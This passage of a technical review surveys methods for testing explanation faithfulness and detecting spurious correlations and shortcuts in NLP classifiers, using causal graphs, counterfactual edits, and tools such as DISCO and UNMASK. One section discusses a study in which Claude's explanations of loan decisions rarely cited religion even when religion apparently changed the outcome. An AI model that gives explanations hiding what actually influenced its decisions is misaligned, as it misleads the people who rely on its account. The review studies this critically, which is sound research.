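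Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people understand models. But their human participants' confidence rose far more than their accuracy, which is at least as much reason to worry. The gains of the language-model judges are weak evidence that explanations help people, because judge and human predictions agreed only about 60% of the time. Some of those gains may also come from a greater willingness to answer. The judges could decline to make a prediction, and before seeing explanations the weaker one scored only 40.5%, worse than guessing, on one set of yes-or-no questions.

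The participants' comments suggest that explanations help when they supply a relevant fact. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to predict the answer to a question about how many students are guaranteed lunch. An explanation can supply such a fact even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its first answer. Better prediction is therefore stronger evidence that an explanation is useful than that it is faithful.

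### Self-consistency and random answers

Parcalabescu and Frank argued in 2024 that many tests of faithfulness instead measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with one another. According to Siegel and colleagues, Parcalabescu and Frank think it matters whether a test uses the model's probabilities or only its written answers. Siegel and colleagues compared two versions of their own correlation test and found that the one without probabilities accounted for 92% of the variation in the other. Using probabilities therefore changes the results little in practice. It also doesn't answer the objection that these tests measure self-consistency, because probabilities are outputs too.

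How much the objection matters depends on the kind of claim in the explanation. Changing the text can directly test a claim about how the answer depends on it, such as "I chose her for her skills, and gender played no part." Comparing outputs cannot confirm a claim about steps inside the model, such as "I first compared their skills and then considered their experience." A failed test is also more informative than a passed one. Explanations are incomplete if gender changes the answer and they never mention it, but explanations that pass may still omit an influence that nobody tested.

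A language model can also give the same text different labels, because it draws each word at random from a list of probabilities unless the user sets a parameter called the temperature to zero. If a model calls a CV "qualified" with probability 0.6, two runs on the same CV will disagree 48% of the time. A single changed label after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit caused the change.

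It is also unclear what the counterfactual answer would be. Suppose the model called this CV "qualified", and an edit lowers the probability of that label from 0.6 to 0.5. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues for simply running the model on the edited CV, so the probability that it would have said "qualified" is 0.5. Chatzi and colleagues (2025) instead reuse the random numbers that produced the first answer. Most of the random numbers that gave "qualified" before would do so again, so the probability is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. Another way of turning random numbers into labels gives 0.17, even though the two CVs still have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 of being labelled "qualified".

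Beckers objects that keeping the random numbers makes the answer depend on irrelevant details of the software. If the program takes its random numbers from the clock, the model's output for another text could depend on the day it ran. Beckers's approach seems right for explaining a classifier, since users want to know how the model responds to CVs in general. It also works for any commercial model, because it requires only running the model again.

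Researchers can set the temperature to zero, as Kalyvas and colleagues did, or compare how often the model gives each answer over many runs, as Matton and colleagues did. To check whether unstable answers could explain their results, Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for one Llama model. Of the edits that had failed to change the model's answer, 91.4% failed under every wording.

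Random variation in Claude's answers complicates the loan result more. Arcuschin and colleagues collected one response to each version of an application. Their significance test compares how many decisions changed in each direction, so random changes tend to cancel out. But they calculated how often Claude cited religion across all changed decisions, including any random changes. For example, if 8.7% of applications changed from rejected to approved when a minority religion was mentioned, and 5% changed from approved to rejected, the difference would be the 3.7 points they found. Up to 10 of the 13.7 points of change could then be random, and a faithful explanation would not cite religion in those cases. Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed, and this low rate may exaggerate how often it hid a real influence.

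## How training data tie irrelevant features to labels

The methods described so far can show that a classifier responds to a feature such as an applicant's religion. That response may be a mistake, depending on how the feature came to predict the label. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training data, but changing it alone would not change the true label, so something other than its own effect must have produced the correlation.

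### Common causes, selection and writers' habits

In the graphs below, Y is the label, X is the text, and Z is a property of the text that should not affect the prediction.

| Source of the correlation | Causal graph | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Y ← U → Z → X | The type of product (U) affects how cheerful reviewers are (Z) and how readily readers vote a review helpful (Y) |
| Selection | Y → S ← Z → X, where the data contain only cases with S = 1 | A film's rating (Y) and genre (Z) both affect whether it gets the 100 reviews needed to enter the dataset (S) |
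| Feature produced by the label | Y → Z → X | A crowd worker who has to write a contradiction (Y) falls back on negation (Z) |

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from product reviews. If book reviewers are more upbeat than clothing reviewers, and book buyers are also more likely to mark reviews as helpful, cheerful reviews will get more "helpful" votes even if no reader cares about cheerfulness. This correlation would disappear on a site that sells only clothes.

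Selection can link properties that are otherwise unrelated. Suppose that half of horror films and half of romantic comedies are excellent. Every romantic comedy gets 100 reviews, but only the excellent horror films do. Every horror film in the dataset is then excellent, compared with half of the romantic comedies, so the word "zombie" predicts a high rating.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use selection as a simple model of human bias in data collection. Imagine that "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative texts, but that the collector rejects a negative text containing it with probability r and draws another. Among the collected texts with "amazing", the share of positive ones is

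P(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.5, two thirds of these texts are positive. Collecting more texts in the same way keeps the share at about two thirds and makes its deviation from a half easier to detect, and presumably easier for a classifier to learn.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, built artificial versions of all three graphs for training experiments. To simulate a feature caused by the label, they inserted "pine" or "ash" before common words such as "the" in film plot descriptions. The inserted word matched the genre label in 70% of the texts in one half of the training data and 90% in the other. For a common cause, a hidden random variable changed some labels and determined, with a few errors, which word they inserted. For selection, they left the texts unchanged and kept mostly long descriptions of romances and short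 descriptions of thrillers, so that length predicted the genre.

### Whether the text or the label came first

Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, give a rule for deciding whether a text causes its label or the label causes the text. Whichever existed first is usually the cause, provided that someone produced the other in response to it. For example, readers vote on a review's helpfulness after reading it, so the text determines the label. But a film already has a genre when someone summarises its plot, so in that case the label shapes the text. Researchers call predicting the genre from the summary anti-causal, because the classifier infers a cause from its effect.

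In some tasks, either the label or the text can be treated as the cause of the other. Jin and colleagues treat the sentiment of a review as a cause of its wording. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, treats the text as the cause in a similar task, but notes that the direction depends on whether the label represents the writer's intention or an annotator's reading. Either direction could fit the restaurant reviews of Abraham and colleagues, because the diners presumably had an opinion before they wrote, but the dataset's star ratings came from crowd workers who read the finished texts.

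The direction of causation between text and label affects which features count as irrelevant. Adding complaints to a review can change how helpful readers find it, but rewriting a plot summary can't change the film's genre. Taken literally, the definition of a spurious feature would therefore cover every word in the summary. One solution is to ask which label a careful reader would give the edited text. Another, which Eisenstein mentions, is to ask which features of the text would change if the label were different.

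The second test awkwardly counts negation words in NLI as legitimate clues, because crowd workers would have used fewer of them if asked for an entailment instead of a contradiction. These words have the same graph, Y → Z → X, as a good clue, such as a murder in the summary of a thriller. Distinguishing the two requires a judgement about which is more stable. Thrillers elsewhere will still contain murders, but other writers may not share the crowd workers' habit.

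The direction of causation also determines what stays constant when the data change. Suppose a summary's wording is twice as likely for a thriller as for a romance. If half the films in a catalogue are thrillers and the rest are romances, the probability that a film with this summary is a thriller is 67%. If only a tenth are thrillers, the probability is 18%, even though people write summaries the same way. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the genres balanced in all their data to avoid this complication. In the helpfulness task, a different mix of reviews need not change how readers vote on any particular review.

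### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues wanted a precise definition of what it means for a classifier to ignore an irrelevant property. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had been set to z and all else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

with exceptions allowed only for texts that have zero probability. This is a requirement on every text, so an average effect of zero is not enough.

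Counterfactual texts are usually unavailable, so Veitch and colleagues looked for consequences of invariance that they could observe in ordinary data. Their argument starts with the part of the text that Z does not influence, here called X₀. An invariant classifier can depend only on X₀, because if its output depended on anything that varied with Z, changing Z would change the output for some text. So if X₀ is independent of Z, the classifier's output is too.

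The causal graph shows when that happens. Two variables can be associated through a path of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. Holding a variable on the path fixed normally blocks it. The exception is a variable at which two arrows meet, which blocks the path until someone holds it fixed. Applied to the examples, this gives three results:

- **Film genre.** The label causes X₀, and every open path from X₀ to Z runs back through the label. Holding the label fixed blocks them, so f(X) is independent of Z given Y. This is true whether a common cause, selection or the label itself ties Z to Y.
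- **Helpfulness with a common cause.** The path is X₀ → Y ← U → Z. Two arrows meet at Y, so the path is already blocked and f(X) is independent of Z. Holding Y fixed would open it.
- **Helpfulness with selection.** The path is X₀ → Y → S ← Z. The dataset holds S fixed, which opens the path, and holding Y fixed blocks it again. So f(X) is independent of Z given Y, but only if Z has no influence on the label through other parts of the text.

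If a common cause and selection both operate in the helpfulness task, the theorem gives no condition at all.

Two invented tasks show why the conditions are not interchangeable. In the first, 90 of 100 romance summaries are long, compared with 10 of 100 thriller summaries. A classifier that ignores length gets every genre right. In the second, 100 book reviews are all positive, 100 clothing reviews are all negative, and half of each group is informative. Readers vote every book review helpful, but only the informative clothing reviews. A classifier that ignores sentiment predicts "helpful" for the informative reviews, so it misses the 50 uninformative book reviews that readers also voted helpful.

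| Prediction counted | Among | Long summaries or positive reviews | Short summaries or negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Romance" | all summaries | 90% | 10% |
| "Romance" | actual romances | 100% | 100% |
| "Helpful" | all reviews | 50% | 50% |
| "Helpful" | reviews that readers voted helpful | 50% | 100% |

Both classifiers are invariant, yet each fails the other task's check. An analyst who required equal rates of "romance" for long and short summaries would reject a perfect classifier. When Z is a protected characteristic such as gender, the two checks are the fairness criteria called demographic parity and equalised odds. Demographic parity requires equal prediction rates across groups, and equalised odds requires equal rates across groups among people with the same true label. Veitch and colleagues point out that the causal graph determines which criterion follows from counterfactual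 invariance.

The derivation also assumes that nothing else ties Z to X₀. If cheerful reviewers tend to write about different topics, a classifier that relies on topic can fail the check even though changing a review's cheerfulness would never change the classifier's output. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their work. A failed check is therefore evidence against invariance only to the extent that the graph is right.

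### Passing the check does not prove invariance

A classifier can satisfy the correct condition and still respond to Z in every text. Suppose it predicts "helpful" for positive reviews that mention the price and for negative reviews that don't, and "unhelpful" for the rest. If half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones mention the price, it predicts "helpful" for 50% of each. Its output is then independent of sentiment, as the condition for a common cause requires, but changing only a review's sentiment always reverses the prediction.

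This follows the pattern of an example in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* by Fawkes and Evans (2023). They prove more generally that, for a classifier with two possible outputs, no set of independence conditions limits how often an intervention on Z changes the prediction, unless the classifier always gives the same answer. Veitch and colleagues had already described their own conditions as necessary but not sufficient, but they found that training a classifier to satisfy the condition that matched its task made it less sensitive to edits. The proof is consistent with this finding because it concerns what the conditions guarantee, not what training usually produces.

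Fawkes and Evans also prove that when all variables are discrete, as words are, an invariant classifier in almost every causal model can use only variables that Z does not influence. Exceptions require an exact coincidence, such as Z adding exactly 2 to a number when the classifier checks only whether that number is odd or even.

This restriction is mild for an actor's name, because the rest of the review can stay the same. It is severe for a property that affects most of the text. In the artificial CVs of Toker and colleagues, gender influences education, which influences work experience, so a classifier invariant to the total effect of gender generally could not use either. If everything in a text depends on Z, the only invariant classifier gives every text the same answer.

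### Which correlations count as spurious

Gardner and colleagues define spurious features without a causal graph. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature, such as the presence of one word, predicts the label. In their view, every task that requires understanding language should be like this, so any correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. For example, "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader would not judge a film review by that word alone. They argue that the word's usual association with praise reflects how people write film reviews, not what sentences mean.

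They concede that the correlation is useful if the only goal is to classify film reviews accurately, but they want a system that understands how language expresses sentiment. By that standard, ordinary datasets are full of spurious features. In SNLI, even common words such as "for" and "to" were significantly associated with the neutral label.

Eisenstein replies with a toy grammar in which each sentence has a subject, a verb ("was" or "was not") and an adjective. The verb and adjective together determine the sentiment. One parameter controls how often people praise pizza and criticise sushi, and two others control how often they use negation in positive and negative sentences. The table gives the counts for 100 sentences with invented settings. In these, 80% of the sentences about pizza and 20% of the sentences about sushi are positive, and "not" appears in a fifth of the positive sentences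 and a fifth of the negative ones.

| Expression | Sentences containing it | Of these, positive | Effect of replacing it with its alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pizza" | 50 | 40 | the label never changes |
| "delicious" | 50 | 40 | the label always changes |
| "was not" | 20 | 10 | the label always changes |

"Pizza" and "delicious" predict the label equally well, but only "delicious" affects it. The phrase "was not" affects the label but doesn't predict it, because "was not disappointing" is as common as "was not delicious". We therefore can't tell from a word's correlation with the label whether the word affects it.

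The grammar also shows how demanding Gardner and colleagues' standard is. All three expressions would stop predicting the label only if people liked pizza and sushi equally and used negation in exactly half of all sentences. Eisenstein observes that ordinary writing does not meet these conditions, yet is not biased in any reasonable sense, and that a larger grammar would add more conditions. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* warns of a related trade-off.

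 According to this 2022 paper, balancing a dataset too little leaves spurious correlations in it, while balancing it too much discards meaningful signal.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A test set in which no word predicts the label is valuable because a system can't score well on it by counting words. But this standard doesn't work as a guide to what a classifier should ignore, since a classifier that ignored "delicious" would misread the sentence. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on features that predict the label but could be altered without changing it. "Pizza" is such a feature, and its correlation with the label could easily reverse among reviewers who prefer sushi.

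A correlation can vary between datasets without being spurious. Feder and colleagues give the example of "boring", which may be a stronger sign of a bad review for a book than for a kitchen appliance. The word is still directly relevant to the reviewer's opinion in both cases.

### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

Negation in NLI fits neither side's account well. It affects the label, yet researchers have good reason to worry when a classifier relies on it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, deal with such cases by asking two questions about a feature and a label y:

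probability of necessity (PN) = P(label would no longer be y if the feature were replaced | feature present, label is y)

probability of sufficiency (PS) = P(label would become y if the feature were added | feature absent, label is not y)

In an invented example, the premise is "A man is asleep on a bench" and the hypothesis "The man is not resting" is labeled "contradiction". Removing "not" changes the label to "entailment". If removing or replacing "not" changes the label in 8 of 10 such contradictions, the PN of "not" is 0.8. An exception would be the hypothesis "The man is wide awake and shouting 'This will not work!'", which contradicts the premise with or without "not".

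The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of entailed and neutral hypotheses without negation that would become contradictions if "not" were added. Adding "not" to the entailed hypothesis "The man is resting" produces a contradiction, but adding it to the neutral hypothesis "The man is waiting for a train" does not, because the premise leaves open whether he is waiting for one. If 9 of 10 entailed hypotheses and none of 10 neutral ones become contradictions, the PS is 9/20, or 0.45.

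Joshi and colleagues treat a feature as more spurious the further its probability of sufficiency (PS) falls below 1, and they divide spurious features by their probability of necessity (PN). A film title such as "Titanic" in a review has a PN and a PS near zero, so it is irrelevant and a classifier should ignore it. The word "not" is necessary but not sufficient, so a classifier should use it together with the rest of the sentence. They admit that their definition, taken strictly, makes almost every feature in language spurious, because context can nearly always change a feature's effect.

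They estimated PN by having a language model replace the feature and then labelling the results themselves. PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation. The sample of 20 examples is too small to distinguish the first two figures, but both are clearly above zero. They did not estimate PS, but describe it as low for negation. The invented figure of 0.45 suggests that PS may be moderate, though negation would still be far from sufficient.

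Joshi and colleagues object that counterfactual invariance is the wrong goal for necessary features, because changing those features can change the true label. They are right about the definition, since a classifier that gave the same answer with and without "not" would often be wrong. But the independence condition does not guarantee invariance, which is an advantage for negation. Veitch and colleagues treat NLI as an anti-causal task, so their condition compares predictions among examples with the same label. A classifier that is always right therefore satisfies it, however much it relies on "not".

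### Why the data cannot settle which features are spurious

In Eisenstein's grammar, an analyst could still discover that "pizza" is irrelevant by comparing sentences with the same verb and adjective. Within each group, the subject makes no difference to the label. This matching works because the subject, verb and adjective can occur in every combination, and the verb and adjective fully determine the label.

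With real data, the comparison can fail even if the analyst has unlimited examples. In the helpfulness task, book buyers vote more generously whatever a review contains. Among equally informative reviews, the cheerful ones would therefore still have more votes even though cheerfulness has no effect on readers, and the figures would be the same if it did. Grunenwald and colleagues gave a fifth of their training plot descriptions a wrong label before inserting "pine" or "ash". The inserted word therefore predicted the recorded label better than the plot alone could, and only someone who knew how they had made the data could tell that the word was not a clue to the genre.

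Eisenstein concludes that any useful definition of a spurious feature requires knowledge of the task. It is often enough to know that a film's cast should not change a reviewer's verdict, or that crowd workers received the label before they wrote the text. A statistical search can list the words that predict a label, but deciding which of them are spurious requires such knowledge or new evidence, such as edited texts that people have relabelled.

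## Finding spurious patterns and checking that a model relies on them

To find shortcuts, an analyst first looks for spurious features in the training data and then checks whether the trained classifier relies on them. This check is necessary because a classifier can learn its task without using every predictive feature in the data.

### One correlation, two classifiers

Suppose a word appears in 200 of 2,000 NLI hypotheses, and 120 of those 200 are contradictions. Of the 1,800 hypotheses without the word, 600 are contradictions.

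| Hypotheses | Contradictions | Other labels | Odds of a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the word | 120 | 80 | 1.5 |
| Without the word | 600 | 1,200 | 0.5 |

The odds ratio is 1.5/0.5 = 3, where 1 would mean no association. This ratio describes the data, so it would be the same for any classifier trained on them.

The analyst rewrites 100 of the 120 contradictions to remove the word while keeping the hypothesis in contradiction with the premise. One classifier's average probability of "contradiction" falls from 0.85 to 0.70, and another's falls from 0.85 to 0.84. If the changes have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the standard error of each average change is 30/√100 = 3 points. The first classifier's 15-point drop is five standard errors, so it clearly responds to the edits. The second classifier's 1-point drop is no evidence that it responds, although the data are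 still compatible with a true drop of up to about 7 points.

### Testing whether a word affects the label

In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) tried to separate spurious words such as "Spielberg", which predicts a positive film review because many people like Spielberg's films, from genuine ones such as "wonderful". They first trained a simple classifier that gives each word a weight, and took the few hundred words with the largest weights as candidates.

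For every sentence s that contains a candidate word w, the method looks for the most similar context in a sentence s* without w. The context is the five words on either side, and BERT's vectors supply the measure of similarity. With labels of 1 for positive and −1 for negative, the estimated effect of the word is the average difference between the labels of the matched sentences:

effect of w = (1/N) Σ (label of s − label of s*)

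This is the matching method described earlier, except that the outcome is the human label instead of a classifier's output. In one pair, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence and "it's rare to see a movie that" from a negative one, which is evidence that "refreshing" matters. In another, "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" and "it works under the direction of kevin" both come from positive sentences, which suggests that the name doesn't matter. A single pair is weak evidence because the label may depend on words outside the short context. For example, the "rare" sentence is probably negative because of how it continues.

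Many words have no close match in a collection of 10,000 to 20,000 sentences, so Wang and Culotta used the estimated effect as one input to a second small classifier, which predicts whether a person would call a word spurious or genuine. Its other inputs include the effect among the five closest matches, several measures of how close the matches are, and the word's weight in the first classifier. Two annotators supplied the correct answers and agreed on 96% of the words.

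The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the word classifier rates a randomly chosen spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a randomly chosen genuine word. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| | Film reviews | Kindle reviews | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | sentiment | sentiment | toxicity | toxicity |
| Spurious / genuine words | 90 / 174 | 119 / 100 | 40 / 73 | 72 / 45 |
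| AUC, trained on words from the same dataset | 0.776 | 0.657 | 0.823 | 0.686 |
| AUC, trained on words from the other dataset for that task | 0.741 | 0.699 | 0.726 | 0.744 |

These scores are moderate, but the test was hard because every candidate word strongly predicted the label. Training on another dataset lowered the average score only slightly, from 0.736 to 0.728, although the score for Wikipedia comments fell by almost 0.10. With so few labelled words, the smaller differences may be due to chance. This transfer is useful because someone with a new collection of reviews could reuse an existing word classifier instead of labelling words again.

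The word classifier for film reviews gave more weight to the average closeness of the matches (1.3) than to the estimated effect (0.8). Wang and Culotta treat close matches as evidence that a word is genuine. This link seems to be a useful regularity, not a causal estimate. Perhaps words of praise appear in stock phrases that are easy to match, while names and topics do not.

A further problem affects even a perfect estimate of a word's effect. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations*, give the sentence "This movie is excellent and marvelous", where the two words of praise are redundant, like "delicious" and "superb" in the restaurant review. The estimated effect of each word is therefore small. They measured how much such effects shrink on the Kindle reviews, with labels of 0 and 1:

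| Surplus of other sentiment words on the same side | Average effect of a positive word | Average effect of a negative word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.547 | −0.493 |
| 1 | 0.459 | −0.498 |
| 2 | 0.289 | −0.325 |
| 3 | 0.239 | −0.207 |

A surplus of 2 in the column for positive words means the rest of the sentence has two more positive words than negative ones. Words that people mostly use in very positive reviews will therefore have smaller average effects than words that often appear alone, and a fixed threshold could wrongly mark them as spurious. How often this happens depends on the estimated effects of truly spurious words, which the comparison leaves out. If those effects are close to zero, even 0.2 is enough to tell the two kinds apart.

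In a later paper, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rank words by their probabilities of necessity and sufficiency instead. Sufficiency helps here, but necessity has the same weakness as the average effect, because "excellent" isn't necessary for a positive label if "marvelous" is also in the text.

### Starting from the trained model

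Another approach starts with the words that a trained classifier seems to use and looks for spurious ones among them. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) does this in three stages. The first ranks words by BERT's attention scores, which show how much each token contributes to the vector that BERT classifies. The second runs the same classifier on another dataset and keeps the words that rank much higher on the original one. If the original dataset is film reviews and the other is restaurant reviews, this should keep "Spielberg" but drop "great", which should matter in both.

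The second stage also keeps words such as "delicious", which are relevant but specific to one subject. The third stage therefore replaces each remaining word with synonyms or similar terms and keeps the word only if the classifier's accuracy changes enough. In a review of a bread container, replacing one "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive. Three crowd workers then judged whether each of the top 50 words determined the sentiment of sentences containing it. The table shows the share of words that did not and were therefore counted as real shortcuts.

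| Dataset | After attention ranking | After comparing datasets | After synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film sentences | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The synonym swaps made the biggest difference for films and restaurants. Kitchen reviews were easy because brand names such as Cuisinart and Pyrex already dominated the list. Wang and colleagues also tested a classifier that distinguished surgeons from physicians, using biographies that earlier researchers had selected so that gender predicted occupation. The method's top 50 words included nine of the twelve known gender words, with six in the top ten.

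The swaps can miss a shortcut that synonyms share. If a classifier treats all mentions of baked goods as bad signs, "loaf" will have the same effect as "bread", so the method will judge "bread" to be genuine and discard it. The first stage also depends on attention scores, which Wang and colleagues admit may not accurately reflect how a model works. They got similar results when they used integrated gradients instead, where 34% of the top 50 for SST-2 and 60% for Yelp were shortcuts.

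*Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues, 2023) objects to the second stage because a word that is useful in every dataset can still be a shortcut. For example, a classifier may rely on "good" in "This movie is not good". Joshi and colleagues would call such a word necessary but not sufficient.

One method masks the words of a text one at a time, starting with the least important, until the prediction changes. The words that remained just before the change are the suspected trigger. The method then tests whether the trigger leads to the same prediction in a different dataset and whether the classifier is less accurate than usual on texts that contain it. On a harder NLI dataset, a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI predicted contradiction in 80.3% of cases with "never" in the hypothesis. The method also identified "soon" as a trigger for "neutral",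 which earlier studies had not reported. But texts with a trigger may be harder for other reasons, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the trigger caused the errors.

Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), in *DISCO*, test the trigger more directly by putting it into new texts. DISCO first collects word sequences that occur often in the training data and measures how strongly each one goes with a prediction. The measure uses the model's own predictions y, not the true labels:

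association of sequence s with y = log[ P(y | s) / P(y) ] / −log P(s, y)

The association score runs from −1, when a sequence s and a label y never occur together, through 0, when they are independent, to 1, when they always occur together. DISCO then keeps the sequence fixed and replaces the text around it with neutral contexts, for which the classifier gives the two labels almost equal probabilities. If the average probability of y is above 0.7, the sequence becomes a rule. Zhang and colleagues treat this replacement as the intervention do(s), because it breaks the link between the sequence and the texts in which it normally appears.

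Of the sequences that passed the association test, the check kept 17 of 67 for SST-2, 154 of 228 for a set of film reviews, and 127 of 130 for a reading-comprehension dataset. The rules include "because he's" for negative reviews and "in its" for positive ones. Zhang and colleagues also planted phrases such as "ten nine eight seven" in the training texts. When 80% of the texts contained a planted phrase and 90% of those had the matching label, DISCO found every phrase in three of the four datasets.

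DISCO's rules describe the model, so it mainly helps with the second step, checking that the model relies on a pattern. People still have to decide which rules are spurious, and they often disagree. Four machine-learning developers agreed completely about the rules for reading comprehension, but their agreement about one model's rules for SST-2 was no better than chance. Some of those SST-2 rules were as short as "n't".

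The causal check also has weaknesses. The prediction for a neutral text is easy to change. Removing a phrase strong enough to raise a probability from 50% to 70% would lower a 95% prediction only to about 89%. Pasting a phrase into an unrelated text also tends to produce nonsense, such as the test text "the cinematography and general beauty of this part 't seem to breathtaking". Such texts are unlike the training data, which is the problem that Hase and colleagues raised about masking words.

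### From proposed pattern to measured effect

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, put the two steps into one automatic procedure, published in August 2026. It works as follows for NLI:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes patterns that should be irrelevant to the task. For each pattern it writes a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example.
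2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description, and GPT-4o corrects faulty code. The procedure then merges patterns that are nearly the same.
3. The code runs on every example. A pattern survives if it is significantly associated with a label, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5, in 70% of the examples and again in the other 30%. The procedure keeps the ten patterns with the best combination of odds ratio, frequency and accuracy in predicting the label.
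4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern and preserve the label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without seeing the original label. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.
5. The classifier runs on the original and the edited text. The pattern counts as used if the average probability of the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points and the drop is statistically significant at the 1% level.

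The first three stages narrow 625 proposals to 10. Writing a pattern as code allows it to be counted in thousands of texts without running a language model on each one. The whole run costs about $10.

Before editing any texts, Ravuru and Srivastava run a test that takes less work. They take examples that contain a pattern but don't have the label associated with it, and check whether the classifier predicts that label unusually often. All ten patterns passed this test for both BERT and RoBERTa, but one then failed the test with edited texts for BERT, and four failed it for RoBERTa. A classifier can therefore seem to rely on a pattern because of something else in the same examples.

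One person checked 100 of the accepted edits, half from NLI and half from a toxicity task. The edits removed the pattern in 98 cases and preserved the label in 94. Five of the NLI edits changed the label, compared with one of the toxicity edits. The NLI errors included changing "never" to "rarely", which softens a contradiction.

### What BERT and RoBERTa used

The table lists the ten NLI patterns. The change is the average drop in BERT's probability for the associated label over three training runs, in percentage points. The number of pairs is the number of original texts that had a successful edit.

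| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change | Pairs | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in both sentences | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | both |
| Over half of the shorter sentence's words in both | entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | 188 | both |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | 141 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | both |
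| "Never", "nothing" or similar in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | 152 | both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | both |
| Words such as "all" or "never" in both, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | BERT |
| "There", "is" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | BERT |
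| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | neither |

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The odds ratios are a poor guide to the size of the effect on BERT. Word-overlap patterns have some of the lowest odds ratios but the three largest effects, perhaps because they are common. More than 88% of the entailments in the sample share at least three words with their premise.

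Ravuru and Srivastava emphasise the last row, where the pattern with the highest odds ratio fails the test for both classifiers. They conclude that a model won't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. The conclusion is right, but this row is weak evidence for it. BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points, more than for two of the patterns that count as used. The drop wasn't statistically significant because the test had only 27 pairs, which gave it a 34% chance of detecting a drop of that size.

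The effect isn't small relative to its spread either. It is 0.32 standard deviations in one training run, compared with about 0.28 for negation words in the hypothesis, which had 421 pairs. With the same average and spread, about 70 pairs would have reached significance. The odds ratio is also uncertain, because the reported figures imply that the pattern occurred in only about six of the 1,500 examples used for the second statistical check, five of them contradictions. It would be more accurate to say that nobody has yet shown whether BERT uses this pattern.

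The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better evidence. When the hypothesis contains "there", "is" or a similar word followed by "no" or "none", the odds ratio is 5.39, and BERT's probability fell by 6.8 points on 78 such pairs. RoBERTa's response to the same pairs was almost exactly zero in the training run for which Ravuru and Srivastava give details. Both models learned from the same examples, so the correlation in the data can't explain the difference.

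### What each edit changes

Some of the nine patterns are variants of the same shortcut. Three are versions of word overlap, one concerns length, and the other five concern negation or words such as "always". Several often occur together, and GPT-4o removes them together. Its edit of an example about temples in Nepal removed four patterns, and the effect of that edit counts towards all four. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the measured drop is therefore an upper bound on what each pattern contributes. BERT may respond only to negation in the hypothesis, and some more complicated patterns may count as used because they contain it.

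Removing patterns together is useful when clues are redundant because it shows their combined effect. Removing them one at a time shows whether the classifier needs each one. An analyst would want both results, but UNMASK reports only the joint result for NLI.

The example from Nepal also shows that an edit can remove the words the code looks for without removing the negation. The original hypothesis says that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" may take the pagoda form because "no one" knows the style. GPT-4o changed this to say that the temples "cannot" use it because the style is "unknown". The code searches for "no", "not", "can't" and similar words, but "cannot" isn't on its list, so it classifies the edited sentence as not negated. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the listed words, and may underestimate how strongly BERT responds to negation in general.

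Other features of the test could make the effects look too large. Removing shared words from an entailment requires a paraphrase, and paraphrased entailments can be harder even for a classifier that reasons correctly. The classifiers were also trained on the original texts but not the edited ones, and a classifier may be more confident about a text it has seen before, whatever the edit removed. Yang and colleagues subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase in their test on medical questions, but the changes reported for this test are not corrected in that way. RoBERTa barely responded to one set of edits, which suggests that new wording alone doesn't always lower confidence, but those edits concerned negation, not overlap.

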